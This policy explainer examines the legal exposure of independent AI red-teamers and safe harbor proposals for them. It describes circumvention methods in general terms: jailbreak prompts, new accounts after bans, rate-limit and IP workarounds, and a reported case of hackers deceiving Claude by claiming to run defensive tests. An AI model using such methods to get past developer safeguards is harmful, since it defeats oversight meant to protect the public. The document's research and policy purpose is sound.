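Legal fees could hurt a researcher more than damages. Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's consumer terms require users to cover the company's losses from a breach, including its legal fees, whereas OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses and organisations, and only for claims by outsiders. Such a clause may not apply when the company itself sues. California courts usually read indemnity clauses as covering outsiders' claims, and if a contract entitles only one side to recover its legal fees, California law gives that right to whichever side wins. SpaceXSI's terms choose Texas law, under which a claimant who wins damages for breach of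 contract can generally recover its lawyers' fees, but a defendant who wins generally can't. The terms also send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, so a researcher in Boston would have to defend herself there.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these contracts give companies much power in court, though companies present them in policy debates as an important tool against misuse. Copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or its answers, so the company may have little to license. Courts have also sometimes refused to let a contract create copyright-like control over material that copyright leaves free. This argument is strongest against the rules on copying answers and building rival models, and seems weaker against a promise not to attack the service.

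### Suing under the CFAA

The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets a victim sue. A developer would have to prove that the researcher obtained information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access she had. It would also normally need to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the system. If it won, it could recover those economic losses and get an injunction. The CFAA doesn't entitle the winner to legal fees.

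For decades, it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as exceeding authorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). If it did, lying about one's age on a dating site could be a federal crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a group of academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on recruitment websites to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The websites' terms prohibited false information, so the academics, fearing prosecution, sued the government before starting, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union. The judge held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide. The ruling helps bias researchers, but it came from a single trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

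The Supreme Court narrowed the law the following year in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It asked whether the "gates" to a part of the computer are up or down, so someone who may enter an area doesn't break the CFAA by entering for a bad reason.

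As long as our researcher has a valid account, this reasoning protects her fairly well, because the developer allowed her to send prompts and she did so. The company could argue that a model's refusal is itself a gate and that a jailbreak bypasses it. This argument seems weak, because a refusal is a response from the model and doesn't close off a separate part of the system. It would be stronger if she had extracted hidden instructions or another user's data. The Court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract can close one too.

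Her second account is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough for CFAA liability. But it still found against Power Ventures, a small company that had kept collecting Facebook data after Facebook told it by letter to stop and tried to block its connection. A notice closing the researcher's account looks rather like that letter. The same court's later decision in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* offers little help, because it concerned pages anyone could see without logging in, and most chatbots' full services require an account.

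*hiQ* also shows that a small company can win early rulings on the CFAA and still lose on contract. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. In 2019 and again in 2022, the appeals court found serious doubt that copying public pages could break the CFAA, and it upheld a temporary order protecting hiQ's access. But LinkedIn had also claimed breach of contract, and later in 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ, which by then had largely stopped operating, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping. A chatbot developer would probably also have a better chance with its contract than with the CFAA, although it would struggle to show a loss anywhere near $500,000.

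### What the Justice Department's policy covers

In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, where the results are used mainly to promote security or safety. It applies only to the department's prosecutors, so a private company can still sue a researcher over the same conduct, and the policy provides no defence.

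It also fits AI testing badly. A chatbot that can be tricked into revealing another user's data clearly has a security flaw, but one that ranks applicants with certain names lower does not, at least in the ordinary sense of the term. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and synthetic intimate images among the problems that researchers test for and that existing protections may not cover. Weapon-making instructions are a less clear case, because nobody has broken into anything but the result matters for public safety.

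Another part of the policy gives bias testers some protection. It states that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms isn't enough on its own for a federal charge, and it gives fictional accounts on hiring and housing websites as an example. So our researcher is unlikely to face prosecution over the job applications, even if they don't count as security research. But the policy isn't a law, so the department can change it at any time.

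### Suing under Section 1201

To win a claim under Section 1201, the company must prove that the researcher circumvented a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on the model's software. It doesn't need to show any loss and can instead ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The court can add legal fees. If each of the researcher's 2,500 jailbreak attempts counted as a separate act, she could owe between $500,000 and $6.25 million, far more than under any other claim against her.

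A claim against researchers under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act now looks unlikely to succeed. The US Copyright Office refused AI researchers a formal exemption in 2024, but partly because it thought Section 1201 doesn't cover their usual methods. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, these methods include jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Office's view doesn't bind courts, but a researcher threatened with a Section 1201 claim could quote it in her reply. That view doesn't extend to breaking encryption, so someone who does so to study a model for bias might still be liable.

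The researcher's second account is therefore probably harmless under Section 1201, but it may be the riskiest thing she did under the CFAA.

### What companies have done

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Most of the researchers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how many suspensions there were or whether each one was unreasonable.

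*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes only one case in detail, that of Reid Southen, a film artist and one of the paper's co-authors. In January 2024, Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, sometimes from prompts that didn't name the film. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. The paper adds that suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts.

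Around that time Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* treats this as a way of deterring research into copyright. On its face the clause covers infringement, not testing, but someone who deliberately prompts for copyrighted characters to prove that the model produces them could reasonably worry that Midjourney would apply it to them.

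In September 2024, after releasing its first reasoning model, o1, OpenAI warned some users that they would lose access if they kept trying to make the model reveal the hidden text in which it worked through problems. Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, received one of these warnings by email. OpenAI had given both safety and competition as reasons for hiding the text. An automated filter could easily have flagged a professional tester along with everyone else.

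The best-documented enforcement of 2025 concerned competitors and software developers. In April, Anthropic had GitHub, a code-sharing website, remove a reconstructed copy of the source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. In August, it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code in ways Anthropic's terms prohibited, but said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. So a developer can separate safety testing from other uses if it wants to, though an unknown graduate student might not get the same treatment as a large, well-known company like OpenAI.

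Henderson and Lemley found that users regularly broke AI terms of use, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had not sued anyone for money or an injunction to enforce the terms. Neither *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* nor Davidson and colleagues, writing in January 2026, report any lawsuit by an AI developer against a good-faith evaluator.

The closest example comes from 2024, when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright suit and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI meant that the Times had used prompts designed to make ChatGPT repeat the newspaper's articles, in breach of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI didn't sue over this, but the accusation shows how a company might describe a tester's work to a judge.

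The lack of lawsuits is not very surprising. A developer would spend far more on lawyers than it could recover, a suit would draw attention to the flaw, and the developer can suspend the researcher's account for free. The lack of lawsuits does suggest that a researcher who behaves responsibly is unlikely to be sued. It doesn't show how unlikely, because researchers who feared a suit may have avoided the work most likely to provoke one.

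### Why companies want these powers

A developer sees a user's prompts but usually has to guess the motive. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, including attempts to bypass safety protections. A careful researcher and a would-be bomb-maker could send the same prompt, and neither would yet have published anything that might reveal their motive.

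Attackers also pretend to be testers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. The hackers told the model, among other things, that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. If users could avoid suspension just by saying they were doing research, attackers like these would say so.

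Model copying is also hard to distinguish from research. A competitor that trains its own model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation, needs a large and varied set of prompts, much as an evaluator does. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Our researcher sent 5,000 prompts from one account, so a simple limit on volume would catch her but not the accused companies.

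Too little enforcement also causes harm. Davidson and colleagues object to terms that block independent research, but they criticise xAI for failing to act against users who had Grok undress women and children in photographs. They cite an estimate of at least 20,000 such images in about two weeks from December 25, 2025. A company that couldn't suspend users quickly would be worse at stopping this abuse.

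These are good reasons to let a company suspend a user before investigating, but much weaker reasons to keep the suspension once a university has confirmed who the researcher is and what she was doing, or to reserve the right to sue her.

### Has the risk reduced research?

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes how legal uncertainty affects researchers who keep testing. Some wait until someone else has tested a system without trouble, then copy that person's approach. Some share findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish, which makes the work harder to reproduce. Others choose safer subjects, such as mild text prompts instead of offensive images. The paper acknowledges that its sample left out anyone the uncertainty had stopped from testing altogether, so it may well miss the people most affected.

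The terms do not seem to have stopped red teaming in general. The same paper cites about twenty studies of attacks on released models, on topics such as prompts in less common languages, persuasion techniques and ways to remove a model's safeguards by further training. Several are by its co-authors.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that most of the research was on Meta's Llama models, which need no account, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. We would expect roughly this pattern if researchers feared suspension, but it is only weak evidence that they did. OpenAI's models were also the most widely used and Llama was convenient for experiments, so both would probably have attracted a lot of testing anyway.

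The terms may also affect social scientists who never attempt a jailbreak. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions and that OpenAI restricts classifying people by personal traits or social behaviour. Both practices are routine in psychology and computational social science. OpenAI also requires its approval for national-security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link to a process for requesting it. They studied the documents and didn't interview researchers, so they could identify projects the terms could block but not how many researchers had dropped one.

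Universities and funders could make this worse. A researcher might reasonably judge that no company will sue over a study of chatbots and loneliness, but her university's lawyers may be more cautious when they read the contract, because they have to sign off on the project and gain little if it succeeds.

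## What would a safe harbor for AI testers protect, and who offers one?

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who meet stated conditions from a penalty they might otherwise face. Software companies have offered safe harbors to security researchers for years, usually in a vulnerability disclosure policy, a public document stating what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. An AI tester needs protection from lawsuits (a legal safe harbor) and from losing access to the model (a technical safe harbor). Developers have so far closed testers' accounts rather than sued them, so a promise that covers only lawsuits would not protect testers from the usual penalty.

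### The 2024 proposal

Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 22 co-authors asked developers for both kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They released the paper in March 2024 with an open letter, announced on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to a memo that the Federation of American Scientists published that June. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but according to the memo, few had kept that promise.

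The 2024 paper includes model wording for a developer to adopt. In the legal half of that wording, the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It gives up claims under Section 1201, treats the research as "authorized" under the CFAA, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the developer will make it known that the research was in good faith. The CFAA promise probably protects researchers the most, because a developer that has authorised access in writing can hardly argue that it was unauthorised.

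The technical half of the safe harbor is weaker, because the developer promises only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It also agrees to offer an access programme with independent review, to hear appeals, to restore accounts it closed by mistake, and not to limit research because it goes against the developer's interests. A post by the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute also lists rate limits, which cap how fast a user can send requests, among the obstacles a technical safe harbor should remove.

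Both halves cover research into any behaviour of the system, including outputs that the usage policy forbids. A study of biased hiring advice would qualify, though it often wouldn't under a policy written for security flaws.

In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. They may not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. A researcher who accidentally finds another user's data must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies.

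The proposed safe harbor's main condition is that the company must not have "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith. Researchers could test first and justify their conduct later, in court if a company sued them. The idea comes from a 2022 Knight Institute proposal for research on social media, under which protection depends on what people do rather than who they are.

That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide about a suspicious account within hours. The paper suggests two ways to help. One is to let universities, nonprofits or a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers vet people in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, give them to researchers it trusts, and answer for any misuse.

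The other is registration. Before testing, a researcher files a form telling the company who she is, which account she will use, which forbidden topics she will test and when. If a filter flags her account, the company looks for the form and can suspend the account if it finds none. If it finds one, it checks whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether her prompts fit her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. If it still has doubts, it can suspend the account and contact her supervisor. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

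Requiring testers to register can again make protection depend on who they are. Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, would have had no recognised research institution to list.

### Somewhere to send the report

A safe harbor that requires researchers to report flaws is of little use if nobody receives the reports. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a follow-up paper by 34 authors on this problem. A trick that works on one model often works on others, yet researchers tend to report it to one company or to nobody.

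The follow-up proposes a standard report form that lists the system tested, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw is a bad output, the researcher should also state how often it appears, since a model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 attempts needs a different response from one that does so half the time. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Companies would accept anonymous reports and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

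Longpre and Appel also want companies to promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke the rules. This would put researchers who can't pay a lawyer in a much better position than the 2024 wording, which requires them to be able to justify their conduct.

Part of the reporting system now exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that turns one submission into a report for many recipients (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Reporters have to fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It gives researchers no legal protection, but a dated report could help them prove later that they disclosed a flaw promptly.

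### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne runs bug bounties, programmes in which organisations pay outsiders for finding flaws. On January 20, 2026, it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). An adopter promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. These promises cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls.

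HackerOne's guide for customers says the research it covers tests for behaviour "unique to AI systems", such as unintended outputs, safety bypasses and problems with robustness. The guide takes its standard for good faith from security research and closely follows the Justice Department's policy, which requires testers to try to avoid harm and to use the results mainly for security or safety, so extortion, for example, does not qualify.

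The guide handles disputes better than older policies do. The organisation and the researcher should try to agree on whether the research was in good faith, rather than leaving the organisation to decide alone. If they can't agree, they should look to accepted best practice, though the guide names nobody to settle the dispute. An adopter also can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified for it.

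HackerOne includes its older safe harbor for ordinary software in new programmes by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names an AI developer that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI version. Adopting it also doesn't expand the list of systems a programme lets people test, so a company could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot off the list.

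### What the developers offer

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests developers' models for them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties that accept only approved applicants and require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep the findings secret.

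The table combines their findings from August 2026 with CyberScoop's report, the 2024 comparison and the consumer terms described earlier.

| Policy | What it covers | Protection from suit | Protection from suspension | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's framework | AI behaviour, including safety bypasses, on systems the adopter lists | Yes | Partial, through limited exemptions from the adopter's terms | Depends on the adopter's disclosure rules |
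| OpenAI | Security, "academic model safety research", and weapons-related jailbreaks by approved testers | Yes for security, with unclear limits for safety research | None in its consumer terms | Not for bounty findings, which stay under an NDA |
| Anthropic | Security, weapons-related jailbreaks by approved testers, and cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 by anyone | For security research, with good faith at Anthropic's discretion in 2024 | None in its consumer terms | Yes for security and cyber findings once the timing is agreed, but only with consent for weapons findings |
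| Google | Security, with jailbreaks excluded | No known promise for jailbreaks | Only within Google's own testing programmes | No agreed rule for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Security and privacy, with jailbreaks excluded | For security research, with good faith at Meta's discretion in 2024 | Not needed for Llama models run locally | No agreed rule for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXSI | Security, with jailbreaks sent to an email address | No known promise for jailbreaks | Only with official red-team status or written consent | No agreed rule for jailbreaks |

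None of the five developers clearly protects someone who tests for bias, although OpenAI's phrase "academic model safety research" might stretch that far.

Anthropic's rules on publication vary a lot. Its general disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks only to coordinate the timing. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks is similarly open, letting anyone submit without an NDA and report the same jailbreak to other companies, though it pays nothing. But participants in its weapons bounty need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the open cyber programme to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over its hacking abilities.

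Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, particularly if it yields weapons instructions, but it is harder to defend once the company has fixed the flaw. An indefinite NDA also makes it unclear whether a researcher can warn another company whose model has the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the harmful prompts and answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and let them notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

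An email address for reports does not guarantee that anyone will respond personally. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used the one provided by SpaceXSI, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave call SpaceXAI, to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automatic. The company may have been disorganised, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it may have wanted to avoid a record of known flaws that could help people who later sue for negligence.

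### Auditors, the EU and new laws

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a safe harbor for auditors as well as independent researchers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They worry that auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, because an auditor earning modest fees could face a huge lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. The safe harbor would protect against both lawsuits and account suspensions. It would cover only people who follow published rules of engagement, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information, and they may have to prove afterwards that they met these conditions.

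Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity because it could create a "liability gap". Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a model that then injures people. If a safe harbor protected the auditor, and the developer escaped liability by pointing to the audit, the injured people would have nobody to sue. Developers could adopt most of the safe harbor they propose by contract, without waiting for a law.

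The strongest safe harbor text that large developers have accepted is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It commits developers to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

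The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to help meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Code's main weakness as a safe harbor is that developers choose the evaluators from applicants, using criteria they publish themselves, so someone who opens an account and starts testing probably gets no protection.

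American lawmakers have concentrated on what developers must do. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors for security research, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review, which was mainly about people who use AI models to test other systems, found that none of the ten bills gives them a safe harbor or creates a new offence for researchers.

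Disclose.io infers that these laws could even make companies stricter, because a developer that must document how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to block anything that resembles one. Connecticut's law limits the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed, so an authorised test is not an attack. But the definition doesn't stop a developer from suspending the person who ran the test.

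U.S. senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023. The 2021 text would have protected people from lawsuits and prosecution for collecting social media data for research or journalism, if they took care to protect users' privacy. Neither version passed, and neither was written for chatbots.

The UK has gone further on one narrow subject: in November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. Making such images is a crime even for testers, so no company's promise could protect them from prosecution. The next month, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was also working on a legal defence for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act, the British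 counterpart of the CFAA.

### One suspended account

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit spends ten days trying jailbreaks on a public chatbot from her own account, without telling the company. One prompt gets the model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, and an automated filter closes her account before she reports it.

Under the policies in the table, she could appeal. At OpenAI or Anthropic, she could also apply to join the weapons bounty and sign the NDA. At Google, she might struggle to report the jailbreak at all. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which she may no longer be able to reach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that these tools had no place to describe a jailbreak method.

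If the company had adopted the 2024 model wording, she would be safe from a lawsuit as long as she now reported the flaw promptly and kept the details confidential. The company would also have to hear her appeal and restore her account if it found she had acted in good faith. The registration system would protect her less. Because she never registered, the company could suspend her, and the detailed appeal procedure is for people who registered. The 2025 proposal would add a proper place to send her report, anonymously if she preferred, and copies would go to other companies whose models might have the same flaw.

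HackerOne's framework would help her if the company had adopted it and listed the chatbot. It is meant to protect good-faith work done before a report, so her ten days of silence would not count against her if she disclosed the flaw responsibly now. The exemption from the terms of service would give her a good argument that the suspension was a mistake, but companies that adopt the framework don't expressly promise to reopen accounts.

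The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover the suspension if the company had published rules for testing and she had followed them. The EU Code would do the same only if the company had already accepted her as an evaluator. In that case, she could also publish after 30 business days, unless the company could show that doing so would materially increase a serious risk. The state laws that Disclose.io reviewed would not restore her account.

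### Would attackers use it as cover?

A promise not to sue gives attackers very little. Those who use false names worry little about civil suits, and anyone who keeps a jailbreak to use or sell it has broken the duty to report. A promise not to suspend accounts is more dangerous, because a judgement months later comes too late to stop someone from obtaining weapons instructions. The hackers who told Claude in 2025 that they were running defensive tests would have benefited from a rule that kept their accounts open.

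A company can limit this danger by suspending accounts first and reviewing quickly, or by protecting only people for whom an institution has vouched. Both approaches have drawbacks for honest researchers. A 30-day appeal can ruin an experiment if the developer updates the model in the meantime. A university that must answer for every misuse of its keys will probably turn away the applicants with the riskiest projects.

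Model copying is easier to control. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges, a total that would take 3,200 researchers sending 5,000 prompts each. If each registered researcher were limited to a few tens of thousands of prompts, a safe harbor would be a poor route for copying on that scale. A smaller set of well-chosen answers could still help a competitor train a model for a narrow task. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* acknowledges a tension between wider access and protecting companies' intellectual property, and calls for more empirical work on the trade-offs.

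### Promises that end, and people they don't bind

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Twitter offered researchers a special API in 2021 and later shut it down. HackerOne's rule against retroactive withdrawal protects work a researcher has already done, and US courts can sometimes hold a company to a public promise that someone reasonably relied on. Neither helps a doctoral student who is halfway through a three-year project when the policy changes.

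A developer's promise also binds only the developer. If a researcher gets an image generator to reproduce a film character and publishes the result, the studio can still sue her. Companies that adopt HackerOne's terms promise "support" in such a case, and under the 2024 wording the developer confirms that she acted in good faith. A letter from the developer would be useful evidence, but she would still have to find and pay a lawyer.

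A safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors either. The 2024 proposal covers civil but not criminal liability, and it calls for separate government rules on testing that produces illegal content. Written authorisation from the developer would make a CFAA prosecution difficult, since the prosecutor has to prove that the access was unauthorised. It would be no defence to possessing child abuse images, which is why FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and refers people who report it to the authorities instead of accepting it. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne had pressed the Justice Department to explain how its policy on good-faith security research applies to AI, and launched its own framework without that guidance.

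### Who pays to prove good faith?

Proving good faith could cost a researcher more than the original claim. Good faith depends partly on motive, and a US judge deciding a motion to dismiss must normally assume that the facts in the complaint are true. A developer that alleges bad faith with some supporting detail could therefore defeat the motion and proceed to discovery. In the AIPLA survey, discovery accounts for most of the cost of a small copyright case. If the same is true of a contract or CFAA case, a researcher whom the safe harbor fully protects could still run out of money before a judge confirmed that protection.

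The wording of the conditions can reduce this cost. A researcher can prove with one email that she reported a flaw within 14 days, but proving that she used her results "primarily" to promote safety might take depositions and a search of her messages. The default that Longpre and Appel propose would also help, if courts read it as requiring the company to produce its evidence first. The 2024 paper's abstract refers to "indemnifying" safety research, which would normally mean covering a researcher's losses, but its model wording contains no promise to pay anyone's legal bill.

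Most of the benefit of a safe harbor would probably come before any lawsuit. A developer that has publicly promised not to sue good-faith researchers would look bad if it sued one, and the promise gives university lawyers less reason to block a testing project.

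## Why did the US Copyright Office refuse AI researchers an exemption in 2024?

Section 1201 claims are the only claims a developer might bring against a tester for which the government has a regular exemption procedure. An exemption would protect researchers whether or not the developer agreed. Researchers requested one for testing generative AI, but the Copyright Office refused in October 2024. It concluded that their usual methods probably don't violate Section 1201, and that the companies' control over their own services was holding up the research.

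### How the exemption process works

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which exemptions to grant for the next three. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Before making a recommendation, the Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on telecommunications policy within the Commerce Department. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2026 would shift powers from the Library to the Register (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*). The final decision on exemptions could therefore move to the Register too.

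Any person or organisation can petition for an exemption by filing a U.S. Copyright Office form with a short, plain statement of what they want to do and what prevents them. Proving the case is much harder, because supporters must show that their intended use doesn't infringe copyright and that the ban on bypassing digital locks hinders it now or probably will within three years. The Register also weighs the effect on the availability of copyrighted works, on teaching, criticism and research, and on the market for the works.

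The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current cycle, sets out three rounds of written comments. Supporters file their complete legal and factual case, opponents answer it, and supporters reply. Nobody may raise new issues or evidence from the reply round onward. Online hearings follow, and then the Register writes the recommendation. The 2024 cycle took more than 16 months from the opening notice to the final rule.

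A small petitioner therefore needs someone who understands the technology, someone who can argue copyright law, and examples of work that the ban has prevented, all by the first deadline. People who already have an exemption can usually renew it with a paragraph or two and a sworn declaration, but those who were refused have to build a new case in the next cycle.

Even a successful petition covers only the act of bypassing a lock. The Librarian has no power to exempt people who supply others with tools for doing so.

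### The 2024 petition

Jonathan Weiss, an individual petitioner, asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the petition included no draft wording, and Weiss neither filed a first-round comment nor spoke at the hearings. The proposal, which the Office labelled Class 4, might have stalled if better-resourced groups had not taken it up.

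These were HackerOne, a bug-bounty company; OpenPolicy, a technology-policy firm; and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research. They widened the request from bias to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery, toxic language and other harmful output. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but they feared it would not cover these problems. A group of academics, including several who co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, joined during the reply round.

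No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app makers; the two bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of copyright owners' groups called Joint Creators II. The disc licensors worried that an exemption for AI systems might also let people break the disc locks, because manufacturers were putting AI into players and televisions. Opponents also said that Congress should settle such questions, and that supporters had not identified any lock they needed to bypass. Their most damaging argument was that the real obstacle was terms of service, which are contracts the Office can't release anyone from.

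The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office to stress the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. NTIA went further and backed an exemption.

### The Register's reasoning

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, first narrowed the proposal to what the evidence covered. Nearly all the reported difficulties concerned online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, so she left out models that people run themselves and AI built into devices. She also considered only research done without the company's permission, since researchers with permission don't need an exemption.

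Perlmutter thought the researchers' work was probably lawful under copyright law. She found that all four factors courts use to judge fair use would favour them, even if a company could make out a basic case of infringement.

The petition failed because its supporters did not show, as they had to, that Section 1201 was preventing their research. A company that doesn't want outsiders testing its chatbot can close their accounts, limit their requests or change the model halfway through an experiment, and an exemption would prevent none of this. Perlmutter found support for this in the researchers' own evidence. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* had argued that legal protection alone would not stop account suspensions.

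Perlmutter then asked whether the researchers' techniques fell under Section 1201. A measure counts as an access control only if it normally requires something like a password before giving the user access.

A login page is a clear example of such a measure. But a banned researcher who opens a new account logs in with a valid password, and most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials, even without permission, isn't circumvention.

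A rate limit works differently because the user only has to send fewer requests, not supply anything. Researchers often write scripts that wait longer each time they get an error message. Perlmutter saw this as closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it. Switching between internet addresses looks more like evasion, but one court had already rejected a similar claim about blocked addresses because the blocks left other ways into the service.

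The safeguards that make a chatbot refuse requests include filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions, and training that makes harmful answers less likely. Perlmutter found that none of them controls access the way a lock does, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same processing as any other, and even if it defeats the safeguard's purpose, it doesn't disable the safeguard.

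### How good was the evidence of deterrence?

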